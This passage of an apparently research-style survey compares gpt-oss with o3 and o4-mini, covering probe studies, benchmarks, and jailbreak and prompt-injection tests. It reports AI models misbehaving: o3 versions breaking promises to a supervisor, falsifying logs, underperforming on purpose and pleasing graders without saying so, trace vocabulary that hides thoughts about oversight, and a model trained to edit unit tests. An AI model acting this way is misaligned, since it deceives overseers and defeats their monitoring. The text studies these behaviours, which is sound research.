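Accuracy can depend heavily on the type of probe. On R1, the attention probe reached 88.0% accuracy and a linear probe 31.9%, barely above the 28% expected by chance. That linear probe had to work at any point in the trace, which is harder than working at one fixed token. Even so, gpt-oss-20b could hold the information at earlier tokens of the question, so that an attention probe would find what a single-token probe misses.

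Model size may also matter. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models distilled from R1 on MMLU-Redux, and average probe accuracy rose from 55.4% with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% with 32 billion. A smaller model stores fewer facts, so it has more to work out. But size can't fully explain the other study's results, because Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.993 on social norms, a task on which gpt-oss-20b did considerably worse.

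The studies agree that answers are easier to read early when the model doesn't need the trace. They are easier to read early on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond and, in the instruction-tuned models, on social norms than on logical deduction. The measurements are therefore compatible, but the interpretations differ. Boppana and colleagues treat an early readable answer as close to a commitment, while Cox and colleagues found a readable answer on the anachronism task that steering could not shift.

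Forced answering could help explain gpt-oss-20b's low AUC on social norms, and it takes little compute. Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots in the instruction-tuned models, and in most cases the answer stayed the same, but they report no such test for gpt-oss-20b. If gpt-oss-20b gave its usual answers with an empty trace, the low AUC would be a failure of the probe. If its answers often changed, the trace must be helping to determine them. The same test on gpt-oss-120b would show how much the result depends on model size.

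### A constraint that gpt-oss-20b may represent but not use

In a widely shared puzzle, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 scenarios with a similar unstated requirement. Each scenario also had a version that stated the requirement and one in which it no longer applied, for example because the car was already at the car wash.

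| Correct answers | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden requirement | 76.5% | 68.6% |
| Requirement removed | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Requirement stated | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Only the two gpt-oss models scored more than 10 points lower with the hidden requirement than without it. Seven of the others had the opposite problem and often kept following the requirement when it no longer applied.

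To find out whether gpt-oss-20b registers the requirement at all, Li, Krishnan and Padman trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt to tell the hidden-requirement version from the removed one. The best accuracy was 88.0%, at layer 20, with chance at 50%. They then took the activations at that layer and token from the prompt that states the requirement, and patched them into a run on the prompt that hides it. The outcome was the change in

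log P(correct option) − log P(tempting option)

In Qwen3-14B, the same procedure raised this difference by 6.38, which multiplies the odds of the correct option by about 590. In gpt-oss-20b, the difference fell by 0.069, which lowers the odds by about 7% and is well within the noise. The paper concludes that gpt-oss-20b represents the requirement but that this information doesn't reach the decision. It calls this a "routing failure", a term that doesn't refer here to the router that selects experts.

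The result is suggestive, but both halves of the conclusion have weaknesses. The probe separates prompts with different wording, so it may have learned how the versions without the requirement were phrased. Accuracy was already 82.0% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, then stayed almost flat. That pattern is more likely if the probe was picking up words than if the model was gradually inferring a requirement. Keeping all versions of a scenario together in either the training or the test data prevents the probe from memorizing scenarios, but not from learning the style of the edits. A probe trained on one way of removing the requirement and tested on another would be more convincing.

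The patch in gpt-oss-20b was applied at layer 20 of 24, which leaves few layers to act on the change. In Qwen3-14B, it was applied at layer 27 of 40. Layer 7 of gpt-oss-20b had the same 88.0% accuracy as layer 20 and would be a natural layer to try next. Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers might work where patching one did not.

A more serious problem for a reasoning model is that they measured the preference at the last token of the prompt, where gpt-oss would normally begin its trace instead of answering. A patch could change the reasoning that follows without affecting that measurement. Letting the model write a full trace after the patch and comparing the final answers would address this.

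### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe's direction w comes from the researcher's training data, and nothing ensures that later parts of the model respond to it. Suppose a later component responds to the activations through its own weights u. After steering, it receives

u · (h + αw) = u · h + α(u · w)

If u and w are at right angles, u · w is zero and the steering has no effect on that component, however accurate the probe is. With 2,880 dimensions, there is room for many such directions. A model's activations might encode that a question is in capital letters, and a probe could detect this perfectly, but it need not affect how the model does the arithmetic.

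Information can also be correlated with the answer without contributing to it. In the anachronism task, a sentence that puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima mixes two periods whatever the model answers. The activations may reflect this mismatch, and since the model usually answers correctly, a probe that detects the mismatch will seem to detect the answer. This could explain why the AUC was high but steering had no effect. Cox and colleagues think their probes mostly pick up general concepts such as implausibility.

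An intervention can fail even when the model uses the targeted information. The model may keep copies of that information at other tokens, or the added vector may be too weak. In gpt-oss, the change may send tokens to different experts, or the model may work out the answer again in its trace.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) steered Qwen3.5-4B when it was about to name one candidate answer, using a direction that should have favored another. The next token changed in only 20 of 400 cases. But when they replaced the full activations at the same layer with those from just before a mention of another candidate, the model named that other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for activations from a random position. A researcher who had tried only steering might have concluded that this layer hardly mattered. The final answer almost never changed,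 even when the intervention had strong control over the next words.

### Controls for what a probe has learned

A probe learns any difference between its groups of examples, including differences in format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (deriving conclusions, generalizing from cases, and finding the best explanation). It reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognize the dataset. After they removed everything in the activations that the dataset, the number of options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

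This drop was more or less inevitable, because removing the dataset also removes the label, along with any real difference between kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that they may have discarded real information. Their experiment shows that this design can't be used to answer the question. Researchers need to vary the property of interest within a single dataset and format. The probes of final answers meet this requirement, since A, B, C and D all occur as answers throughout MMLU-Redux. Cox and colleagues also randomized which option meant "yes".

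The probes for tool calls are more vulnerable to a confound. Some prompts in one benchmark offer no tools, and the other benchmark mixes requests that the tools fit with requests that they don't. A probe could therefore predict the model's choice well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. The useful cases are those in which the model chooses wrongly, because there a probe that tracks tool availability would give a different prediction from one that tracks the model's choice.

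Han and colleagues tested an attention probe for Qwen3-8B on 102 MMLU questions that the model got wrong. The probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, which is good evidence that the probe was not simply solving the questions. The same check would be easy to run on the existing gpt-oss data.

A probe meant to detect a model's decision may instead be predicting its next words. At the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its written reasoning, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a similar probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%. If the option about to appear is also the final answer, a probe that predicts the next words can look as if it had found a decision. The control is to train a second probe, at the same tokens, to predict whichever option the model mentions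 next.

On Qwen3-8B, with MMLU questions and a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, the order reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. It was readable even before the trace had mentioned any option. This supports the early readings on MMLU-Redux, though nobody has yet run this control on gpt-oss.

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, for R1 only, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. This doesn't rule out that a probe could work out part of the answer by itself, because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe capable of this would score near chance. The possibility deserves further study in gpt-oss because probes also had some success on its first few layers, where the activations still largely reflect the words of the text. Comparing the later layers with these early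 ones would show how much of the answer the model itself had added.

Low probe scores also need a control. Han and colleagues added a known answer signal to the activations at several strengths and retrained the probe each time. The probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of full strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. It scored 22.1% on the unaltered activations, so any natural signal of the same form was probably weaker than the weakest one they added. The probe could still have missed a signal in another form. Running this test on gpt-oss-20b would show whether the AUCs before reasoning are low because there is little to find or because the probe is too insensitive to find it.

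## What has already been compared with o3 and o4-mini

Only OpenAI has the weights of o3 and o4-mini, so outside researchers can't repeat the gpt-oss probe experiments on them. Most published comparisons between the open and closed models are therefore of their answers. A few are of their traces. In one such study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, ran the same kind of experiment on both gpt-oss-120b and unreleased versions of o3.

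### Benchmark scores

In the model card, OpenAI compares both gpt-oss models at high effort with o3, o4-mini and the older o3-mini. It says that gpt-oss-120b beats o3-mini and "approaches" o4-mini on AIME, GPQA, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields. It describes the coding and tool-use results in almost the same words.

OpenAI's release post from the same day makes a stronger claim, that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on HLE, MMLU, competitive programming and tool calling, and beats it on AIME. This contradicts the description of gpt-oss-120b as approaching o4-mini's AIME score, unless the two statements refer to different versions of the test. They might, because gpt-oss-120b scores considerably higher with tools. Its score rises from 92.5% to 97.9% on AIME 2025 and from 14.9% to 19.0% on HLE. According to the card, o3-mini was tested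 on AIME without tools, so that comparison isn't like for like either. It is safer to cite the scores and the tool setting than either description.

According to both documents, gpt-oss-120b does better than o4-mini on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health. According to the card, it also nearly matches o3. The results are different on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages.

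| MMMLU accuracy (%) | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Spanish | 81.2 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Swahili | 60.7 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Yoruba | 50.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 78.0 |

gpt-oss-120b's average score across the fourteen languages is 0.6 points above o3-mini's and 3.9 below o4-mini's, though OpenAI calls it close to o4-mini's. Much of the gap with o4-mini comes from two languages. gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini by 9.0 points in Swahili and 8.4 in Yoruba, and by an average of 3.1 in the other twelve. According to the release post, its training text was mostly English, which may be the reason. How well gpt-oss-120b works as a stand-in therefore depends on the subject. Its answers are about as good as o3's on health questions and about as good as o3-mini's on general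 knowledge in Yoruba.

### Safety tests

The card's safety evaluations compare gpt-oss with o4-mini and sometimes GPT-4o, but not with o3. The disallowed-content row below is a simple average of the card's 11 categories, and the jailbreak row gives each model's lowest score across four categories.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, harder set: safe responses | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
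| Jailbreaks: safe responses, lowest category | 97.9% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| System prompt kept secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection resisted | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| PersonQA: correct answers | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA: wrong answers | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

OpenAI also ran an older set of disallowed requests, but recent models score too well on it for the results to distinguish between them. The harder set has long conversations that resemble real use. On that set, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o4-mini in nine categories, tied on extremism, and scored slightly lower on violent illicit requests (81.7% against 84.5%).

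The largest differences are in following the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system messages outrank user messages. Users extracted the system prompt from gpt-oss-120b in 16.8% of attempts and from o4-mini in 0.7%. In the prompt injection test, the system message forbids the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and a user tries to get the model to say it anyway. gpt-oss-120b failed this test 22.0% of the time and o4-mini 8.3%. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why gpt-oss is worse at following the hierarchy. Size alone can't explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20b leaks its system prompt less often than the larger model.

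On PersonQA, a hallucination test that asks for public facts about people, gpt-oss-120b gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 21.1% of the questions and o4-mini to 28.3%, presumably because they declined to answer. On SimpleQA, another hallucination test, the share was higher for gpt-oss-120b (5.0%) than for o4-mini (1.6%). The two models seem to differ in when they decline to answer as well as in how many facts they can recall.

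### Why similar scores do not show similar reasoning

A benchmark of this kind records whether the final answer was right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may have missed the same 20 questions, or two entirely different sets of 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the questions, and would disagree on almost a third. The card has no question-by-question results, so readers can't tell how far gpt-oss and o4-mini fail on the same problems.

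At medium effort, the larger gpt-oss model scores 80.4% on AIME 2024 and the smaller one 80.0%, but they are 7 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Someone who saw only the AIME scores might think the two models were equally capable.

Two models could give identical answers but reach them differently. One might recall a fact that the other derives, or copy a planted answer key while the other solves the problem. Similar scores are still useful to a trace researcher because they make it less likely that the traces differ only because the questions were harder for one model.

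### The vocabulary of o3's traces

OpenAI and Apollo Research have published raw excerpts from o3's reasoning, including some in their 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The excerpts are recognizably English but full of misplaced words. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) includes more excerpts, from a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training. One, about whether anyone will notice the model running code against instructions, includes the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

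Other words o3 uses unusually often are "marinade", "overshadow", "illusions", "disclaim" and "parted". Some uses are interpretable. For example, to "disclaim illusions of oversight" seems to mean to deny that anyone is watching. Others look like verbal tics. In the published traces from one test of whether o3 would underperform on purpose, "marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the same phrase. The anti-scheming study found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often in o3's traces than in ordinary web text. The odd words were more frequent on GPQA science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they are not just a reaction to being tested for bad behavior.

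A second group consists of familiar words used in unusual senses. OpenAI found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" appeared more often as training went on and increasingly referred to whatever might be overseeing or grading the model. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Finding these terms took extensive manual review. They may be a bigger problem for monitoring than "marinade", which is noticeably nonsensical, because a reader can easily take them in their usual sense.

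There seems to be no published count of any of these words in gpt-oss traces. The closest evidence is a forum comment in which a co-author of the anti-scheming study wrote that the team had not observed the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b. The examples in OpenAI's release post are clipped but use words normally, and the high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b suggest that its traces do too.

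Counting these words in gpt-oss traces would be easy. The early version of o3 used "Redwood" up to 350 times per million tokens in some tests. If a word never appears in a million tokens of gpt-oss traces, its true rate is probably below 3 per million (95% confidence, assuming independent occurrences). Fifty traces of 20,000 tokens would be enough, but they should come from varied prompts because the words cluster.

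The vocabulary is also evidence about which model taught gpt-oss. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on unfiltered traces from o3, some of these words would probably appear in its traces. Their apparent absence suggests that OpenAI filtered the traces, used only the answers, or chose a different teacher. The co-author guessed that something filtered the words out after distillation. GPT-5 does write "marinade" and "illusions" in its traces, so its vocabulary resembles o3's more than gpt-oss's does.

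### Drift by default or an unusual model?

In 2026, researchers argued at length on internet forums about why o3 writes this way. One camp, which includes the same co-author, holds that training on outcomes makes language drift by default, because nothing keeps the trace close to ordinary usage when only the final answer is rewarded. Any odd habit that happens to come before correct answers is reinforced along with them. This camp compares the result to private notes, whose shorthand changes over the years until only the writer can read them, and doesn't predict a new language.

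One view is that labs whose models reason in tidy English have probably trained the traces to look that way, deliberately or by accident. Evidence from other models could support this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it example reasoning, and reported that its output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then added fine-tuning and a language reward to get the more readable R1. Meta observed in a coding model that gibberish usually becomes rarer early in training but can increase later, once some gibberish attempts have succeeded. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, up from 0.016% in GPT-5.

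The other camp considers o3 an outlier. Its members have read many traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families and found nothing nearly as strange, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and were probably trained with more reinforcement learning. They think solving problems puts few constraints on the style of a trace, so the style depends on details such as the texts a model imitated before reinforcement learning began.

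They also doubt that terse traces are the first step toward a private code. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg" when solving a puzzle, although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A model inventing an efficient language would not choose the longer encoding, but one imitating human notes might.

The evidence from other models is in dispute. In October 2025, Owain Evans asked in the comments on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* whether only OpenAI's models wrote like this. Jozdien, who was finishing a paper on the subject, answered that R1 and Grok 4 did too, and QwQ to a lesser extent. A skeptic later attributed the R1 examples to badly configured hosting services, which can make a model produce random words. Jozdien recalled that the hosts with clean traces were the ones serving a compressed copy of R1. Such disputes are much easier to settle for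 an open model, since anyone can run the original weights.

The skeptics' best objection is that no trace could ever count against the drift theory if illegible traces count as evidence of drift and legible ones only as evidence of hidden countermeasures. The drift camp's best reply is that developers rarely disclose what they did to their traces, so a legible trace from an undocumented model is weak evidence either way.

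gpt-oss is a useful case because OpenAI has documented at least part of its training. If gpt-oss-120b really lacks the vocabulary, then reinforcement learning similar to o3's, without direct optimization pressure on the traces, isn't enough to produce it. That fits the outlier view slightly better. It doesn't refute drift by default, because supervised fine-tuning on tidy examples could have given gpt-oss its plain style, and OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning each model received.

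### Did safety training make o3 repeat itself?

During the same debate, the co-author discussed more traces that OpenAI had released from o3, produced after reinforcement learning on capabilities but before safety training. They contain "Myself", "Redwood" and other words with shifted meanings, but strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer than in the released model's traces. The finding surprised people on both sides, and the co-author concluded that safety training had caused most of the repetition.

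This is plausible, because deliberative alignment includes fine-tuning on example traces, which directly affects the wording. It is also odd, because the examples were supposed to show sensible reasoning about policy. The comparison has the advantage of using two stages of one model. But OpenAI released only a few of the earlier traces, and safety training also includes reinforcement learning on answers, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

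OpenAI says it gave gpt-oss the same kind of safety training, yet nobody has reported such strings in its traces. Perhaps the training can only amplify a pattern that already exists, and gpt-oss never had it. In that case, researchers can't use gpt-oss to study how the repetition arises, but they could fine-tune a copy on text with o3's vocabulary and test whether further safety training makes the repetition worse.

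Outsiders have tried to find out what the strange words do in o3. One person put some of them into a sudoku prompt and found that o3 ignored them but commented on other random words. Someone else reran the prompt that contained the random words and got a much less clear result. Both were probably reading summaries, which may leave out such remarks. With raw traces and the weights, researchers could delete the words from the trace and check whether the answer changes.

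### Reward-seeking in o3 and gpt-oss-120b

The closest thing to a shared experiment measures reward-seeking, the tendency to do what a model believes its grader rewards. The hint tests did not show whether gpt-oss-120b follows a grader hint to earn reward or because it reads the hint as an instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by keeping the grader's preference out of the prompt.

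They instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that describe a fictional state of affairs. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. Both copies then write Python without any mention of either preference. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

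grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A model that ignored both parties would score zero, and one that always sided with the grader would score 100 percentage points. Giving the user the opposite preference matters because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so writing comprehensions could have been an attempt to please the user. Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of the users.

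They applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three points of style, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, stresses that the change was specific to the grader.

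Another experiment tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. After seeing documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the latest version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. After documents in which the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The latest version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest.

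Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b mainly to validate the method, but they also measured the model as OpenAI released it. On short Python tasks, it already favored the grader, with an average gap of 33 points over the three opponents and 29 points against users. The average gap was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems in a way that taught it to cheat by editing the unit tests.

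To check that the method can identify a model's real preference, Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On the short tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please the user still leaned slightly toward the grader on average, which the researchers attribute partly to the leaning it started with.

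| | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Four stages before safety training | The released model and further-trained copies |
| Fine-tuning on the documents | All weights | A small set of added weights (LoRA) |
| Main result | Average change in log-odds over 14 tests | Gap in percentage points on short Python tasks |
| Trend during original training | Increasing | Unknown, since OpenAI released only the final weights |
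| Honesty experiment | Yes | None reported |

The headline results for gpt-oss-120b and o3 are on different scales, so they can't show which model seeks reward more. Log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 33% to 66% adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 66% to 99% adds about 3.9, although both are rises of 33 percentage points.

It is still interesting that two OpenAI models trained with similar techniques both lean toward the grader, and that gpt-oss-120b does so even after safety training. But the documents about graders may have been more convincing than the others, which would push every model the same way. Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, had a gap of only 2 points with the same documents. That counts against this explanation, though Kimi may also have been less influenced by an OpenAI grader's preferences. The increases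 during o3's training and after the training to cheat are better evidence, because the documents stayed the same.

In separate tests that mentioned graders in the prompt, two of the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of their traces but acted to please it in 39% to 42% of cases. So in at least 7% of cases, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it in the trace. Højmark and colleagues give no matching figures for gpt-oss-120b.

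### Why those versions are not the released o3

o3 went through safety training after the run that Højmark and colleagues studied, so the versions they tested lack it. OpenAI measured how much o3's behavior had changed by release. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the prompt's scenario.

| Test | Metagaming, late version | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late version | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
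|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The changes go in different directions, so no single correction would turn results from the earlier version into estimates for the released one. The last row matters most here because Højmark and colleagues used log falsification as their second honesty experiment and found the same pattern as with the broken promises. Yet the released o3 almost never falsifies the logs in the standard version of that test.

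OpenAI says the drop may mean that o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The company says it is working on ways to tell which. Repeating the experiment with contrasting documents on the released model would help, because it measures behavior and doesn't rely on the trace. Until someone does that, the reward-seeking result applies only to o3 in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that the result also comes from a single run.

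### Activations

Only OpenAI could compare activations across the open and closed models, and it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. A footnote to OpenAI's post on metagaming does briefly describe an attempt to steer o3.

The researchers steered both the late version and the released o3 with a direction derived from pairs of texts, one suggesting an evaluation and the other real use. Steering made the model behave better on some tests and worse on others, and in some cases steering either way removed the misaligned actions. If the direction had captured the model's belief about being tested, steering toward it and away from it should have had opposite effects. OpenAI takes this as a sign that evaluation versus real use is the wrong distinction, at least for this model.

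This result differs from the failed attempt to steer gpt-oss-20b, where steering had almost no effect. In o3, steering did change behavior, but unpredictably. OpenAI reports no equivalent test on gpt-oss, although anyone with the weights could run one using the same pairs of texts.

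## Designing a test that carries a finding to o3 or o4-mini

Outside researchers can't probe o3 or o4-mini, so to test whether a finding about gpt-oss transfers, they have to turn it into a prediction about those models' answers.

### The procedure

1. State the gpt-oss finding narrowly, with the model size, the reasoning effort and the kind of question.
2. Derive a prediction about final answers alone, and list other causes that would lead to the same answers.
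3. Choose the questions, the analysis and the threshold for success before looking at any answer from the closed model.
4. Send identical prompts to gpt-oss and the closed model.
5. Send them to at least one unrelated open model too, such as one from the DeepSeek or Qwen families.

The second step is the hardest, because very different processes can produce the same answers. How much a successful prediction is worth depends on the ratio

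P(predicted answers | the finding holds for o3) / P(predicted answers | it does not)

Suppose a researcher starts 50% confident that a finding transfers. If the predicted pattern would appear 90% of the time when the finding transfers and 80% of the time when it doesn't, seeing the pattern raises that confidence to only 53%. If the pattern would appear 30% of the time when the finding doesn't transfer, seeing it raises the confidence to 75%.

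Unrelated models help to estimate that second figure. Suppose gpt-oss-120b and o3 both miss the same 60 four-option questions and choose the same wrong option on 40 of them. Random choice among the three wrong options would give about 20 matches, which suggests that the models' similar training explains the agreement. But if a Qwen model that also misses those questions chooses the same wrong option as gpt-oss on 38 of them, the options were probably just tempting. The finding may still hold for o3 as a general fact about reasoning models, but the similar training of gpt-oss and o3 would not be the reason. Any single unrelated model may be unusual, so it is better to use two or three with accuracy close to that of gpt-oss.

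The test should allow for three outcomes. If a researcher predicts that extra reasoning changes o3's answers more often on one group of questions than on another, they might require a gap of 2 percentage points. The finding transfers if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies above 2 points, and fails to transfer if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 2 points, the result is inconclusive. Without that third outcome, a test too small to detect the gap would count as evidence against transfer.

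### Access to o3 and o4-mini in December 2026

Most researchers will soon be unable to run the part of such a test that uses o3 or o4-mini. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 in its API on December 11, 2026, and has almost certainly shut down o4-mini there already. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, and by November 18 the model was no longer among the upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI had removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February. As of June, Microsoft planned to retire both models from its Azure cloud service on October 16, although deployments of fine-tuned o4-mini could continue until October 2027.

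OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. The company recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for o3, but it is a different model, so it can't replace o3 in this test.

Researchers who still have access to o3 would benefit from collecting its answers now, even without a finished hypothesis. A useful archive would contain the exact prompts and several answers to each of a few thousand public questions, some with planted hints, at low, medium and high effort. Researchers could then test a prediction years later, as long as they set the threshold for success before reading the relevant answers.

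For o4-mini, researchers must mostly rely on published scores. *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*, a page of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for AI agents, lists the model's accuracy at low effort on nine benchmarks. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, it scored 58.18% with HAL's own agent program. Researchers can use such averages to rule out some predictions, but not to find out which questions the model got wrong.

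OpenAI has also published a few measurements of o3's traces that researchers can try to match on gpt-oss without access to o3. In a later addition to the o3 system card, OpenAI reports that o3's score on CoTControl, which tests how well a model controls its trace on request, approaches 1% for longer traces. Because longer traces are harder to control, researchers have to compare traces of similar length.

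### Does extra reasoning help less on easy questions?

The first example starts from the finding that gpt-oss-120b's answers to easy questions are often readable in its activations from the start of the trace. If those answers are already settled, cutting the reasoning short should reduce accuracy only slightly on easy questions and more on hard ones. Testing this prediction on o3 or o4-mini requires only their answers at different effort levels.

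OpenAI has published suitable scores for both families, all without tools. The gpt-oss scores are in the model card, and the closed models' scores are in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and results. The second test is labeled only "GPQA" in *simple-evals*, but this probably means the Diamond set, since OpenAI's 81.3% for o4-mini is close to the 80% on GPQA Diamond listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance.

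| | MMLU, low to high effort | MMLU errors removed | GPQA, low to high effort | GPQA errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.9% to 90.0% | 29% | 67.1% to 80.1% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.4% to 85.3% | 25% | 56.8% to 71.5% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 84.9% to 86.9% | 13% | 67.6% to 77.2% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 89.5% to 90.3% | 8% | 73.6% to 81.3% | 29% |
| o3 | 92.8% to 93.3% | 7% | 78.6% to 83.4% | 22% |

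In percentage points, gpt-oss-120b gains 4.1 on MMLU and 13.0 on GPQA Diamond, about three times as much. But on MMLU it had fewer errors to correct. The share of errors removed takes this into account:

(accuracy at high effort − accuracy at low effort) / (100% − accuracy at low effort)

This gives 4.1/14.1, or 29%, for MMLU and 13.0/32.9, or 40%, for GPQA Diamond. The gap is still there, but much smaller.

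It could even reverse. Some MMLU questions have wrong answer keys, and more reasoning won't reliably fix the resulting errors. If those keys lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 5 points at every effort level, the model had only 9.1 points of correctable errors at low effort and removed 45% of them, a larger share than on GPQA Diamond. For o4-mini, the same adjustment would raise the MMLU figure to only about 15%. The prediction therefore fits the closed models better than it fits gpt-oss-120b, the model it came from.

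One reason may be that "low" means different things in the two families. At low effort, gpt-oss may write so little that it makes mistakes even on easy questions, while o4-mini still writes enough to work through them. The probes that found settled answers used gpt-oss at high effort, so they don't show what it has settled on when it reasons very little. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens each answer used, so a researcher can compare runs of similar length instead of runs with the same effort label.

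### Error bars for 198 questions

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For gpt-oss-120b, the standard error is 3.3 points at low effort and 2.8 at high effort. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gain is √(3.3² + 2.8²), or about 4.4 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 13.0 ± 8.6 points for the gain. The interval for o4-mini's gain is 7.7 ± 8.2 points, which includes zero.

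The share of errors removed is just as uncertain. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, a similar calculation gives an interval of roughly 15% to 57%, and the 29% for MMLU is well within that range. On this measure, the published averages don't show that effort helps gpt-oss more on the harder test.

Scores for the same questions at both levels aren't really independent, and a researcher with the individual answers can get a tighter estimate. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets wrong at low effort and right at high effort, and c the number that go the other way. Then

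gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If 25 questions improved and 10 got worse, o4-mini's gain would be 7.6 ± 5.8 points, an interval that excludes zero. If 45 improved and 30 got worse, the gain would be the same, but the interval would widen to ± 8.5 points and include zero.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the randomness in how a model answers a set of questions, but a different set would still give a different score. This applies to OpenAI's scores of 67.1% and 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, which must be averages of several runs because no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives either figure. In the o3 system card, OpenAI similarly warns that its confidence intervals, which it calculates by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, leave out some of the variation between problems and can be too narrow for very small datasets.

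### What the pattern would show about o4-mini

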